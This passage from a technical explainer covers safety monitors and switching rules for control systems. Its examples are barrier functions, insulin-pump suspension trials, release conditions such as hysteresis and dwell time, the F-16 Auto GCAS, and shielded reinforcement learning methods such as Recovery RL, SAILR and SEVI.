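$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits at different gaps are as follows.

| Gap | Spare distance | Limit from the barrier function | Limit from a switch at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
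| 30 m | 20 m | accelerate at 5 m/s² at most | none |
| 20 m | 10 m | no acceleration | none |
| 15 m | 5 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder | none |
| 10 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² or harder | brake at 5 m/s² or harder |

The barrier function slows the vehicle earlier and more gently than the switch does. A larger $\gamma$ makes it intervene later and more abruptly, more like the switch.

The gentler method has practical drawbacks. The optimiser has to find an answer in every control period, and Jäger and colleagues point out that some systems may have no action that satisfies the condition within the machine's limits. They also note that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. A plain switch can also turn on and off rapidly unless its release condition prevents it.

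Kim and colleagues compared three methods in simulation. The first was a barrier function built from the predicted path of a backup controller. The second was *model predictive shielding*, which switches to the backup controller if that controller could not safely take over one control period later. The third was gatekeeper. In one task, a robot had to reach the end of a corridor while a faster obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through, and the only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. In the other, a car drove along a clear motorway lane while an obstacle moved in the next lane.

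| | Barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: time with the action unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: computing time per step | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms (1.30 ms in parallel) |
| Motorway: time with the action unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: computing time per step | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms (2.97 ms in parallel) |

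Only gatekeeper got the robot to the end of the corridor. With the other two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. The percentages make the barrier function look more intrusive than it is, because they count a slight correction the same as a complete takeover. The figures are averages of five runs per task. One of the reviewers, Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper.

### Current and predicted readings

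A trigger based on the gap alone uses a current reading, while one that compares the gap with the stopping distance uses a prediction. Insulin pumps provide clinical evidence on both kinds. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures and coma. Many wear a glucose sensor and a pump that delivers insulin continuously, and some pumps stop automatically when the reading is low. Insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops, much as the vehicle keeps moving after it starts to brake.

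In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested a trigger based on the current glucose reading. They randomly assigned 247 patients with a history of low glucose at night to use an insulin pump with or without automatic suspension for three months. Pumps with this feature stopped insulin for up to two hours when the reading fell to 70 mg/dL. Patients could raise the threshold as high as 90 mg/dL, but 96.9% of suspensions happened at 70.

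Patients with the automatic trigger had 1.5 low-glucose episodes a week at night, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A measure that combines the depth and duration of each episode was 37.5% lower with the trigger. Four patients had a severe episode, all in the control group. Average glucose over the three months, measured with a standard blood test, was no worse with the trigger. This is good evidence that the trigger helps, although the manufacturer sponsored the trial and the patients knew which pump they had.

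The trigger often acted too late to prevent an episode. Researchers could evaluate 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours, and glucose was still below 70 mg/dL after 33.1% of them. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* likewise concludes that this kind of suspension makes low glucose less severe but does not prevent it. Sensor error adds to the problem, because the sensors in the trial differed from reference measurements by 13.6% on average, or almost 10 mg/dL at the threshold.

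Newer insulin pumps act on a forecast. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G stops insulin when the glucose reading is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the pump predicts that within 30 minutes it will be no more than 20 mg/dL above that limit. Suppose the limit is 60 mg/dL and glucose is at 110, falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute. The forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 74, so the pump stops insulin at once. A pump that stopped only when the current reading reached 60 would keep delivering insulin for another 42 minutes.

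Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children*, tested a predictive pump from another manufacturer. In their six-week crossover trial, 103 people aged 6 to 72 used the pump with and without predictive suspension, in random order. On average, they spent 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with it and 4.5% without it (medwireNews, *Predictive insulin-suspend algorithm cuts hypoglycemia without consequent hyperglycemia*, 2018), a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The medians were closer, at 2.6% and 3.2%, which suggests that people with frequent lows gained most.

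Acting early can do harm when the forecast is wrong. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 42-night randomised trial of another predictive algorithm. Among adolescents and adults, the share of nights with a reading below 60 mg/dL fell from 33% without the algorithm to 21% with it, but the share that ended with a morning reading above 180 mg/dL rose from 21% to 27%. Among children aged 11 to 14, the share with high morning readings rose from 32% to 42%. The trial recorded no serious adverse events, so the reduction in low readings was probably worth the increase in high ones.

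All three trials compared automatic suspension with an ordinary pump, and the patients and measures differed between trials, so they don't show how much the prediction itself adds. The main argument for prediction is the delay between stopping the pump and seeing an effect.

Current technology can do more than suspend insulin delivery. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, describes hybrid closed-loop systems as the most advanced option. These can increase or decrease insulin delivery, although the user still has to enter meals. In *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Beck and colleagues (2020) studied 109 people who had used a closed-loop system for six months and randomly assigned about half of them to a pump with only predictive suspension. Over the next three months, the time this group spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL fell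 from 70% to 60%, compared with a fall from 71% to 68% in the group that kept the closed loop. A suspension trigger can only withhold insulin, so it cannot bring high glucose down.

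## Choosing the response and the condition for release

With a well-placed threshold, a designer still has to decide what the system does when the trigger condition becomes true and when it stops doing it. The possible responses range from removing a few options to switching the machine off.

### Four responses, from mildest to most severe

The mildest response removes unsafe actions and lets the primary controller choose among the rest. If the vehicle's software can demand braking of 0 to 8 m/s² in whole steps, the monitor deletes 0 to 4 when the gap is below 15 m, and the software picks from 5 to 8. This suits learning agents with a short list of actions, because the agent can still look for the best action among those that remain. The designer needs a way to classify every action as safe or unsafe before the agent chooses. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal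 Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that building this kind of filter, called a shield, requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation. The shield must also stay in place after training. If the designer adds it only after training, the agent's policy may no longer be the best one available under the rule.

Replacing the proposed action with the nearest permitted one works for continuous actions. If the vehicle must brake at 5 m/s² or more, the filter raises a proposed 3.2 m/s² to 5 and leaves a proposed 6 unchanged. Like a control barrier function, this requires a fast optimiser, and it also requires a definition of "nearest". If the vehicle can steer as well as brake, somebody has to decide how many degrees of steering are equivalent to 1 m/s² of braking, and that choice can determine whether the vehicle swerves or stops. This response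 suits a primary controller that is usually almost right, but staying close to the proposed action has no benefit if the software has crashed and its output is meaningless.

A backup controller replaces the primary controller's command entirely, so it suits systems whose primary controller can't be trusted near the boundary. It has to work from every state in which it might take over. Switching to it is abrupt and interrupts the task. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can, which passengers would find unpleasant. They suggest blending the two controllers' commands as the system approaches the boundary, although the blend then needs its own safety argument.

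A machine can shut down and stay down only if it has a state in which it is safe without further control. A ground vehicle can stop, but the location matters, because a car standing in a motorway lane is not safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its nearest equivalent is to circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Shutdown ends the task, and a person has to restart the machine. It suits faults that would probably recur if the machine carried on.

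Designers can combine these responses. The vehicle could use a filter for ordinary corrections, hand over to the backup controller if the optimiser finds no answer in time, and shut down if the backup has taken over three times in an hour.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

The permitted set can be empty when a constraint becomes active, as in the earlier example of an icy road. Suppose the rule is to brake hard enough to stop before the obstacle, and the brakes can decelerate the vehicle by at most 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of the vehicle while it is travelling at 10 m/s, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 10 m/s². An optimiser given this rule will find no solution, and the vehicle may continue with its last command unless the designer has planned for this case.

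The best protection is to activate the constraint earlier, while the state is still in the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability* for the requirement that the monitor must never select an action that leaves no safe action later. But any proof of viability depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and these can fail, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

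The design must therefore also specify what to do when no available action satisfies the constraint. The simplest choice is a fixed default, such as full braking. Braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle still hits the pedestrian, but at 4.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s, with a fifth of the kinetic energy.

A more general method lets the optimiser break the constraint at a price. It adds a *slack variable* $s$, the amount by which the braking rate $a$ falls short of the requirement. If the software proposes to coast, the problem becomes

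$$\min_{a,\,s} \; a^2 + W s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + s \ge 10, \quad 0 \le a \le 8, \quad s \ge 0.$$

The first term measures the departure from the proposal, and $W$ sets the penalty for a breach. With $W = 1$ the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², although it could brake harder, and collides at 7.1 m/s. With $W = 100$ it brakes at the full 8 m/s².

Even with a large penalty weight $W$, the optimiser can slightly breach a constraint that it could have met. If the pedestrian is 8 m away, stopping in time takes 6.25 m/s², which is within the brakes' capacity. With $W = 100$ the optimiser chooses 6.19 m/s², and a vehicle that held this rate would hit the pedestrian at about 1 m/s. To avoid this, the optimiser can work in two stages, first finding the smallest possible breach and then picking the action closest to the proposal among those that achieve it.

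Some rules can also be satisfied separately but not together. If an obstacle ahead requires braking at 5 m/s² or harder and a car close behind requires braking at 3 m/s² or less, no braking rate satisfies both. The designer can rank the rules in advance, so that the system breaks the less important one when they conflict, or use a single program that considers both hazards. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system for fighter aircraft that combines ground avoidance with avoidance of other aircraft, because the combined system can find a better manoeuvre than either system would select alone.

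Having more responses available also makes it less likely that none will work. The fighter system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and start it just before it is too late. This keeps interventions rare, but it leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre goes wrong.

### Why release needs its own condition

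If the same threshold starts and ends the response, the system can keep switching the response on and off indefinitely. Suppose the vehicle follows a lorry that drives at a steady 8 m/s, and the driving software accelerates at 2 m/s² up to 10 m/s whenever it has control. The vehicle reaches the 15 m threshold at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². After 0.8 seconds it is at 6 m/s and the gap is back to 15 m, so the response ends. The software then accelerates, and 2 seconds later the vehicle is back at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m. The vehicle therefore brakes hard every 2.8 seconds for as long as it follows the lorry.

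Engineers call rapid switching *chatter*. Sensor noise makes it worse, because readings near the 15 m threshold fall on either side of it at random. According to Hobbs and colleagues, chatter wears out actuators and can interrupt onboard equipment.

Three common remedies stop the response from switching on and off repeatedly near the threshold. *Hysteresis* uses a separate release threshold. For a vehicle behind a lorry, the response might switch on when the gap falls to 15 m and off when it reaches 20 m. A *dwell time* keeps the response on for a minimum time. A *latch* keeps it on until a person resets it.

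| Release condition | Time between activations | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap back to 15 m | 2.8 s | 6 m/s |
| Gap back to 15 m and at least 1.5 s of braking | 9.8 s | 2.5 m/s |
| Gap back to 20 m | 15.3 s | 0.7 m/s |
| Reset by a person | no second activation before the reset | 0 m/s |

Hysteresis prevents chatter from sensor noise only if the noise is smaller than the distance between the two thresholds. A dwell time limits how often the system can switch, however noisy the sensor is. (Requiring several readings before activation also filters noise, but it delays the response.)

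All three remedies lengthen each intervention. With release at 20 m, the vehicle brakes almost to a standstill behind a lorry that is still moving, which the driver behind will not expect. In this case a gentler response works better than a wider band. The barrier function from the previous section, with $\gamma = 1$ per second, would let the vehicle settle at 8 m/s about 14.4 m behind the lorry, without switching.

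A latch makes sense when the cause of the activation may still be present. If a software bug drove the vehicle at the obstacle, handing control back to the same software risks a repeat. But a latched vehicle stands still until somebody arrives. The monitor also has to store the latched state, so a designer should make sure that a brief power failure doesn't erase it.

Whatever the remedy, the release condition must imply that the trigger condition is false, or control could return while the danger remains. Slagel, White and colleagues made this one of four conditions in a computer-checked safety proof for drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. The other three are that the system starts in an acceptable state, that the primary controller stays safe until the monitor can hand over, and that the backup controller stays safe from every handover state.

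Release at 20 m meets the requirement because a gap of 20 m is never below 15 m. But the two conditions don't have to use the same measurement. In one example by Slagel and colleagues, a drone moves sideways when an oncoming aircraft gets too close ahead, and its normal controller resumes only when the other aircraft is a set distance behind.

### Setting a dwell time from simulation

Besides preventing wear, a dwell time helps keep the system stable. Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, because neither has time to settle the machine. The dwell time should therefore be at least as long as the backup controller needs to settle it.

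In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured this settling time in simulation for a delivery robot with the same 1 m limit as in their 2026 work. A learned controller drove the robot, and the backup controller steered towards a point on the path 1 m ahead at no more than 0.5 m/s. They simulated the backup from 11,907 combinations of starting position and heading on each of 100 random paths, almost 1.2 million runs. They counted a run as settled once the robot had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 seconds.

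The dwell time is 12.45 seconds, the longest settling time among the starting states from which the backup reliably settled the robot. The learned controller regains control only after this time has passed and only if the robot would still be in the safe region one control period later.

The method kept the robot within its limit but made it much slower on a track with square corners. There, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s and strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. With the monitor and backup, the largest deviation fell to 0.708 m and the average speed fell to 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the 0.490 m/s that the backup controller averaged alone. The dwell time helps explain the slowdown. In 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 or 10 m long, so after a switch at a corner, the backup controller drove most of the next side.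 On a gently curving track, the method hardly changed the speed.

Jäger and colleagues suggest an *average* dwell time, which permits some quick returns as long as switches are far enough apart on average. Even a large number of simulations can still miss the worst case. The simulations predicted a deviation of at most 0.681 m, but the monitored robot reached 0.936 m on the square track with a deliberately undertrained controller. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the random paths did not cover. The settling time of 12.45 seconds comes from the same paths, so it could also be too short for such corners.

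### Getting the most out of the untrusted controller

Most switching rules are designed for safety, with use of the primary controller as a by-product. Miller and colleagues sought to maximise that use, with safety as a hard requirement. They first showed that two popular rules do not meet this goal.

Under one popular rule, the monitor predicts what the untrusted controller will do over a fixed time and switches only if the prediction includes a violation. This can be unsafe. Suppose the vehicle is coasting at 10 m/s and the monitor predicts 1 second ahead every 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 10.5 m, it predicts a gap of 0.5 m and allows the vehicle to continue. At 9.5 m, it predicts a collision and brakes, but stopping takes 10 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. Predicting 2 seconds ahead would prevent the collision at this speed, but not at 30 m/s, where the vehicle covers 60 m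 in that time and needs 90 m to stop.

Switching to the backup controller at the edge of the recoverable set is safe, but it can interrupt a manoeuvre that would also have been safe. Suppose the driving software can steer round the obstacle but the backup controller can only brake. The monitor switches to the backup at 10 m even if the software was about to steer safely past.

Miller and colleagues let a reinforcement learning agent do the switching. At each step it chooses which controller runs, and it earns a reward of 1 for choosing the untrusted one. Entering an unsafe state earns a penalty of

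$$p = -\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^n (1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $n$ the number of states. The total reward can never exceed $r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that depends only on the current state either reaches an unsafe state within $n$ steps or never does, since after that it must be repeating itself. Dividing by $\gamma^n$ makes the penalty outweigh all possible rewards even if it comes at the last of those steps. The best policy under the altered rewards is therefore both safe and the best of the safe policies, provided that a safe policy exists.

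The formula gives enormous penalties for realistic systems. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a vehicle with 10,000 states would need a penalty of about $10^{24}$. Miller and colleagues replaced $n$ with the length of a training run, which reduces the penalty to about 424 for runs of 150 steps and 1,485 for runs of 400. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best policy. Neural network training does not guarantee this, so Miller and colleagues tested the network after each round of training and kept the best performer among the versions that proved safe. In one scenario they had to double the size of the network's layers to get a safe policy.

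The learned switch was compared with a method that calculates all the states the untrusted controller could reach. Each scenario was simulated 100 times with varied settings, and neither method had a safety violation in any run.

| Scenario | Untrusted controller in use: learned switch | Untrusted controller in use: reachability method |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another in a straight line | 65.3% | 19.5% |
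| Vehicle following another round a circle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch did much better in three scenarios and worse in the other two, where Miller and colleagues concede that training produced a safe policy but not the best one. It took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability method took 5 to 876. The gain sometimes came with a smaller safety margin. In a separate comparison on the circular course, the learned switch let the follower come within about 0.1 seconds of a collision, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 seconds for the reachability method. With the single aircraft, the learned switch had both more use and a larger margin.

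In the separate comparison, the reachability method caused a violation in one of three car-following tests, even though it switched at the edge of the recoverable set there. The proof of safety covers only runs that start inside that set and follow the model exactly, so at least one of these assumptions probably failed.

A larger concern is that the learned switch depends on how the untrusted driving software behaves. The switch may leave the vehicle in a state from which only that software can escape, because the software always escaped in training. If engineers update the software, they have to train and test the switch again. A switch based on the recoverable set avoids this, which is very useful in a system that is updated often.

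### A deployed example: Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent, uses a backup manoeuvre with automatic release. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. It takes over when that path would come within a safety buffer around the terrain.

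The developers had to decide how late the system could take over. They defined the *time available* as the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from this that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. By the same measure, the vehicle at 10 m/s has 0.5 seconds available when it starts braking at 15 m.

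The response is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted it because it matched their training. The requirements forbid the manoeuvre when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because it doesn't work in those conditions. If the speed is too low, the system must warn the pilot that the protection is unavailable before it is needed, which is another way to handle an empty permitted set. The requirements also rule out activation during landing and aerial refuelling.

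Auto GCAS gives control back as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain, rather than after a fixed time. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point. Release depends on the flight path and not on the pilot's condition, so a pilot who is still unconscious gets control back, and the system has to activate again if the aircraft heads for the ground a second time. In the May 2016 rescue, the student woke up during the recovery and pulled up harder.

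According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 crashes of this kind with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, before Auto GCAS existed, and they killed 24 people. In the latest count of rescues, dated 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch as crediting the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since its introduction in 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Israel's F-16s are to receive the system soon.

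These figures count only successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes, but that figure is not a tally of actual crashes.

Auto GCAS cannot prevent every crash. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that an F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea in December 2023 after its satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The investigation blamed the navigation failure and did not describe the crash as a failure of Auto GCAS. But because Auto GCAS must not activate while a supporting subsystem has a fault, such a failure can disorient the pilot and disable the protection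 at the same time.

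## Training a policy that operates under the rule

Auto GCAS protects pilots who learned to fly without it, but a learning agent may train with its safety rule active from the first attempt. The rule then changes the experience the agent learns from. If a monitor brakes whenever the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle, the driving software gets no data on what would have happened without the braking. The designer has to decide whether to train with the rule active, which action to record when the monitor overrides the agent, and whether to penalise the agent for being overridden.

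### Training with the rule active or adding it later

The simplest approach is to train the agent without the rule and add the monitor afterwards. On a physical machine, this means real collisions during training, and they may continue after training ends. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield in a small grid world where the agent can slip into lava. The shield computes the risk of every action in every state before training, then blocks actions that fail a chosen safety threshold. Over five runs, shielded agents earned high rewards early and committed few violations. Unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. In the experiments of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment.

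A policy learned without the rule may no longer be the best one once the rule applies. Suppose the driving software has learned to steer around obstacles when they are 12 m away. If the designer then adds the 15 m rule, the vehicle brakes before it gets that close and stops in front of obstacles it used to pass. Software trained under the rule could have learned to change lanes at 20 m.

Training under the rule can also make learning faster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In a maze with traps, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. This helps early in training, when agents act almost at random and learn little until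 they have reached the goal a few times. The benefit was much smaller in a pursuit game, where the shield often had nothing to block. There it raised the random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8% and barely improved the trained agent.

### A safety critic with a recovery policy

These shields need a model of the environment. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses recorded violations to learn where the danger is. It has a *task policy*, which pursues the reward and ignores safety, and a *recovery policy*, which learns only to reduce risk. A safety critic determines which policy acts.

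The critic estimates $Q_{risk}(s,a)$, the discounted probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a violation. It learns from the equation

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,E\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 once a violation has occurred. Before that, it is the average risk one step later, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma_{risk}$. After a crash, the estimate therefore rises first for the state just before it, then for the state before that, and so on back along the path.

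At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk, $Q_{risk}$, is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon_{risk}$, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the agent takes an action from the recovery policy, which has learned to choose actions with low $Q_{risk}$.

The discount factor helps determine when the trigger acts, even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, with $\gamma_{risk} = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.3. The recovery policy brakes at 5 m/s². At 10.5 m from the obstacle, the driving software proposes to coast. Coasting would bring the vehicle to 9.5 m, which is too close to stop, so it would certainly collide. But the collision is about 15 steps away, so the critic's estimate is $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.2, which is below the threshold. The estimate first exceeds 0.3 at 8.5 m. The recovery policy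 then brakes, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s. With a threshold of 0.15, braking would have started at 10.5 m and the vehicle would have stopped half a metre short. If $\gamma_{risk}$ is 1, $Q_{risk}$ is the plain probability of a future violation and this problem disappears, though critics are usually harder to train without discounting.

The critic and the recovery policy both need examples of violations before the agent starts. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these deliberately, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. In a task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000. Skipping this preparation made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the agent had started hurt them much less.

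Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it scored about 3 times higher than the next best method, with three runs per method. Most of the competing methods trained a single policy for both reward and safety.

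In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same trigger could call a human supervisor if a recovery policy is hard to learn. But it also means violations usually resulted from late activation or a weak recovery policy rather than a missed activation. If the activation was late, a human who took over at the same moment would have failed too.

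### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When the monitor overrides the agent, the training data could contain the action the agent proposed or the one the monitor took. For example, the agent might propose to coast at 10.5 m, and the monitor might instead brake at 5 m/s², slowing the vehicle safely.

If the data pair this outcome with the proposed action, the software learns that proposing to coast at 10.5 m slows the vehicle, which is true as long as the monitor is there. If the data pair the outcome with the executed action, the software learns the effect of braking, which is the same with or without the monitor. But it gets no information about what happens when it proposes to coast, so it may keep doing so.

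Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on proposed actions, and the critic and recovery policy on executed actions. When they trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed the block task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the opposite advice, that the critic in a shielded system should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a method for training robot arms, also stores executed actions, and its robot needed fewer interventions as training went on. Its task policy also kept learning from 50 successful demonstrations, which may have made up for the missing information, but no experiment isolates the effect of the demonstrations.

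The evidence therefore doesn't favour one choice in every system. Recording proposed actions is riskier if the designer plans to remove the monitor later, because the policy will have learned that coasting towards an obstacle is harmless.

### Penalising activations

Neither Recovery RL nor SEVI penalises the task policy when the recovery policy takes over. The driving software can then leave all the braking to the monitor, which is acceptable only if the monitor is permanent and never fails.

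A penalty would discourage this, but penalising the vehicle whenever it is within 15 m of an obstacle would also teach it to keep away from obstacles, so the rule would never apply. Penalising proposals that the monitor has to override is better, because the vehicle can then approach an obstacle without penalty as long as it brakes in time.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a method called SAILR on this principle. Its trigger compares the proposed action with what a backup policy $\mu$ would do. Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be the estimated discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup policy takes over afterwards. The monitor intervenes if

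$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, if the proposed action is riskier than the backup's action by more than a threshold $\eta$. The difference on the left is called the *advantage*.

At a gap of 10.5 m, coasting for one more step makes a collision certain and braking prevents it, so the monitor intervenes. At 8 m, a backup that can only brake will hit the obstacle whatever the software does in the next step. The advantage is then zero and the monitor does not intervene, so the software can still try steering. A trigger based on the risk itself would keep switching to the backup even though braking could no longer prevent the collision.

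When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy takes over in the real environment, but the learner's episode ends with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that has crashed earns 0 from then on, so the learner loses more by triggering an intervention than by crashing at the same point. Because this penalty builds the rule into the rewards, the designer can use any standard unconstrained learning algorithm.

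This works only if the agent always has at least one action that the monitor would allow. Otherwise the agent may be unable to avoid the penalty, and the best policy could be to collect as much reward as possible before incurring it. The condition holds if $\eta$ is not negative and the backup policy uses the same actions as the agent. It may fail if the backup is an external kill switch.

Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the learned policy after the monitor has been removed. Its discounted probability of a violation is at most

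$$\bar{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting state. The number $\sigma$ allows for underestimates of risk, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible return under the altered rewards. (The published bound also caps $\sigma + \eta$ at $2\gamma$.)

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the backup's estimated risk is 1%, $\sigma$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is 3%. If $\eta$ is 0.01 instead, the middle term alone is 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The requirement on $\varepsilon$ is also strict. Returns can be as high as 100 with this discount factor, so the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by at most one ten-thousandth of that range.

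The intervention also reduces performance somewhat, because the agent can't explore the actions the monitor blocks. The learned policy falls short of any other policy's performance by at most $2P/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the monitor would have overridden the other policy. If $P$ is 1%, the loss is at most about 2 out of 100. Wagener and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard methods had, and that its policies then ran safely without the monitor.

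### Activating when the critic lacks evidence

A learned critic is least reliable where it has the least training data. If the vehicle has never driven on snow, the critic may assign a low risk to coasting at 12 m because that was safe on dry roads. Shithil and Liu gave SEVI a second trigger for this situation.

For each state and proposed action, the SEVI critic outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first gives the estimated risk $\hat{Q}_{risk}$ after a conversion to the range from 0 to 1. The others describe how much evidence supports the estimate, and they give its uncertainty as

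$$\sigma_{epi}^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The recovery policy takes over if

$$\hat{Q}_{risk} \ge \tau_{risk} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_{epi}^2 \ge \tau_{epi}.$$

On snow, the second condition would make the vehicle hand over control even if the first were false. To check that the uncertainty measures a lack of data, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one region where a task often failed. The uncertainty in that region fell each time.

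Both thresholds were set before the robot started learning and then stayed fixed. They were chosen using 50 successful and 50 failed runs that had been kept out of the critic's training data. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

The SEVI experiments covered two simulated tasks and one physical one. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In the other, it had to carry a square nut to a peg. The physical arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. The table compares SEVI with an ordinary safety critic that activated the same recovery policy.

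| Task | $\tau_{risk}$ | $\tau_{epi}$ | Unsafe events, ordinary critic | Unsafe events, SEVI with risk trigger only | Unsafe events, SEVI with both triggers | Reduction from ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.44 | 0.56 | 220 | 234 | 154 | 30.0% |
| Nut | 0.61 | 0.64 | 358 | 360 | 310 | 13.4% |
| USB | 0.65 | 0.45 | 35 | 32 | 15 | 57.1% |

With only the risk trigger, the new critic performed about as well as the ordinary one, so the improvement came from acting on uncertainty. The uncertainty trigger didn't hinder learning. Success rates were 6 percentage points higher than with the ordinary critic in both simulated tasks and 15 points higher in the USB task.

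The risk thresholds are cut-offs on a discounted score, calibrated on a set of runs half of which had failed, so they indicate little about how often the robot fails in normal use. They do not mean that the designers accepted a 65% chance of damage, even though they are much higher than the 0.1% in the earlier example of a needless stop and a collision.

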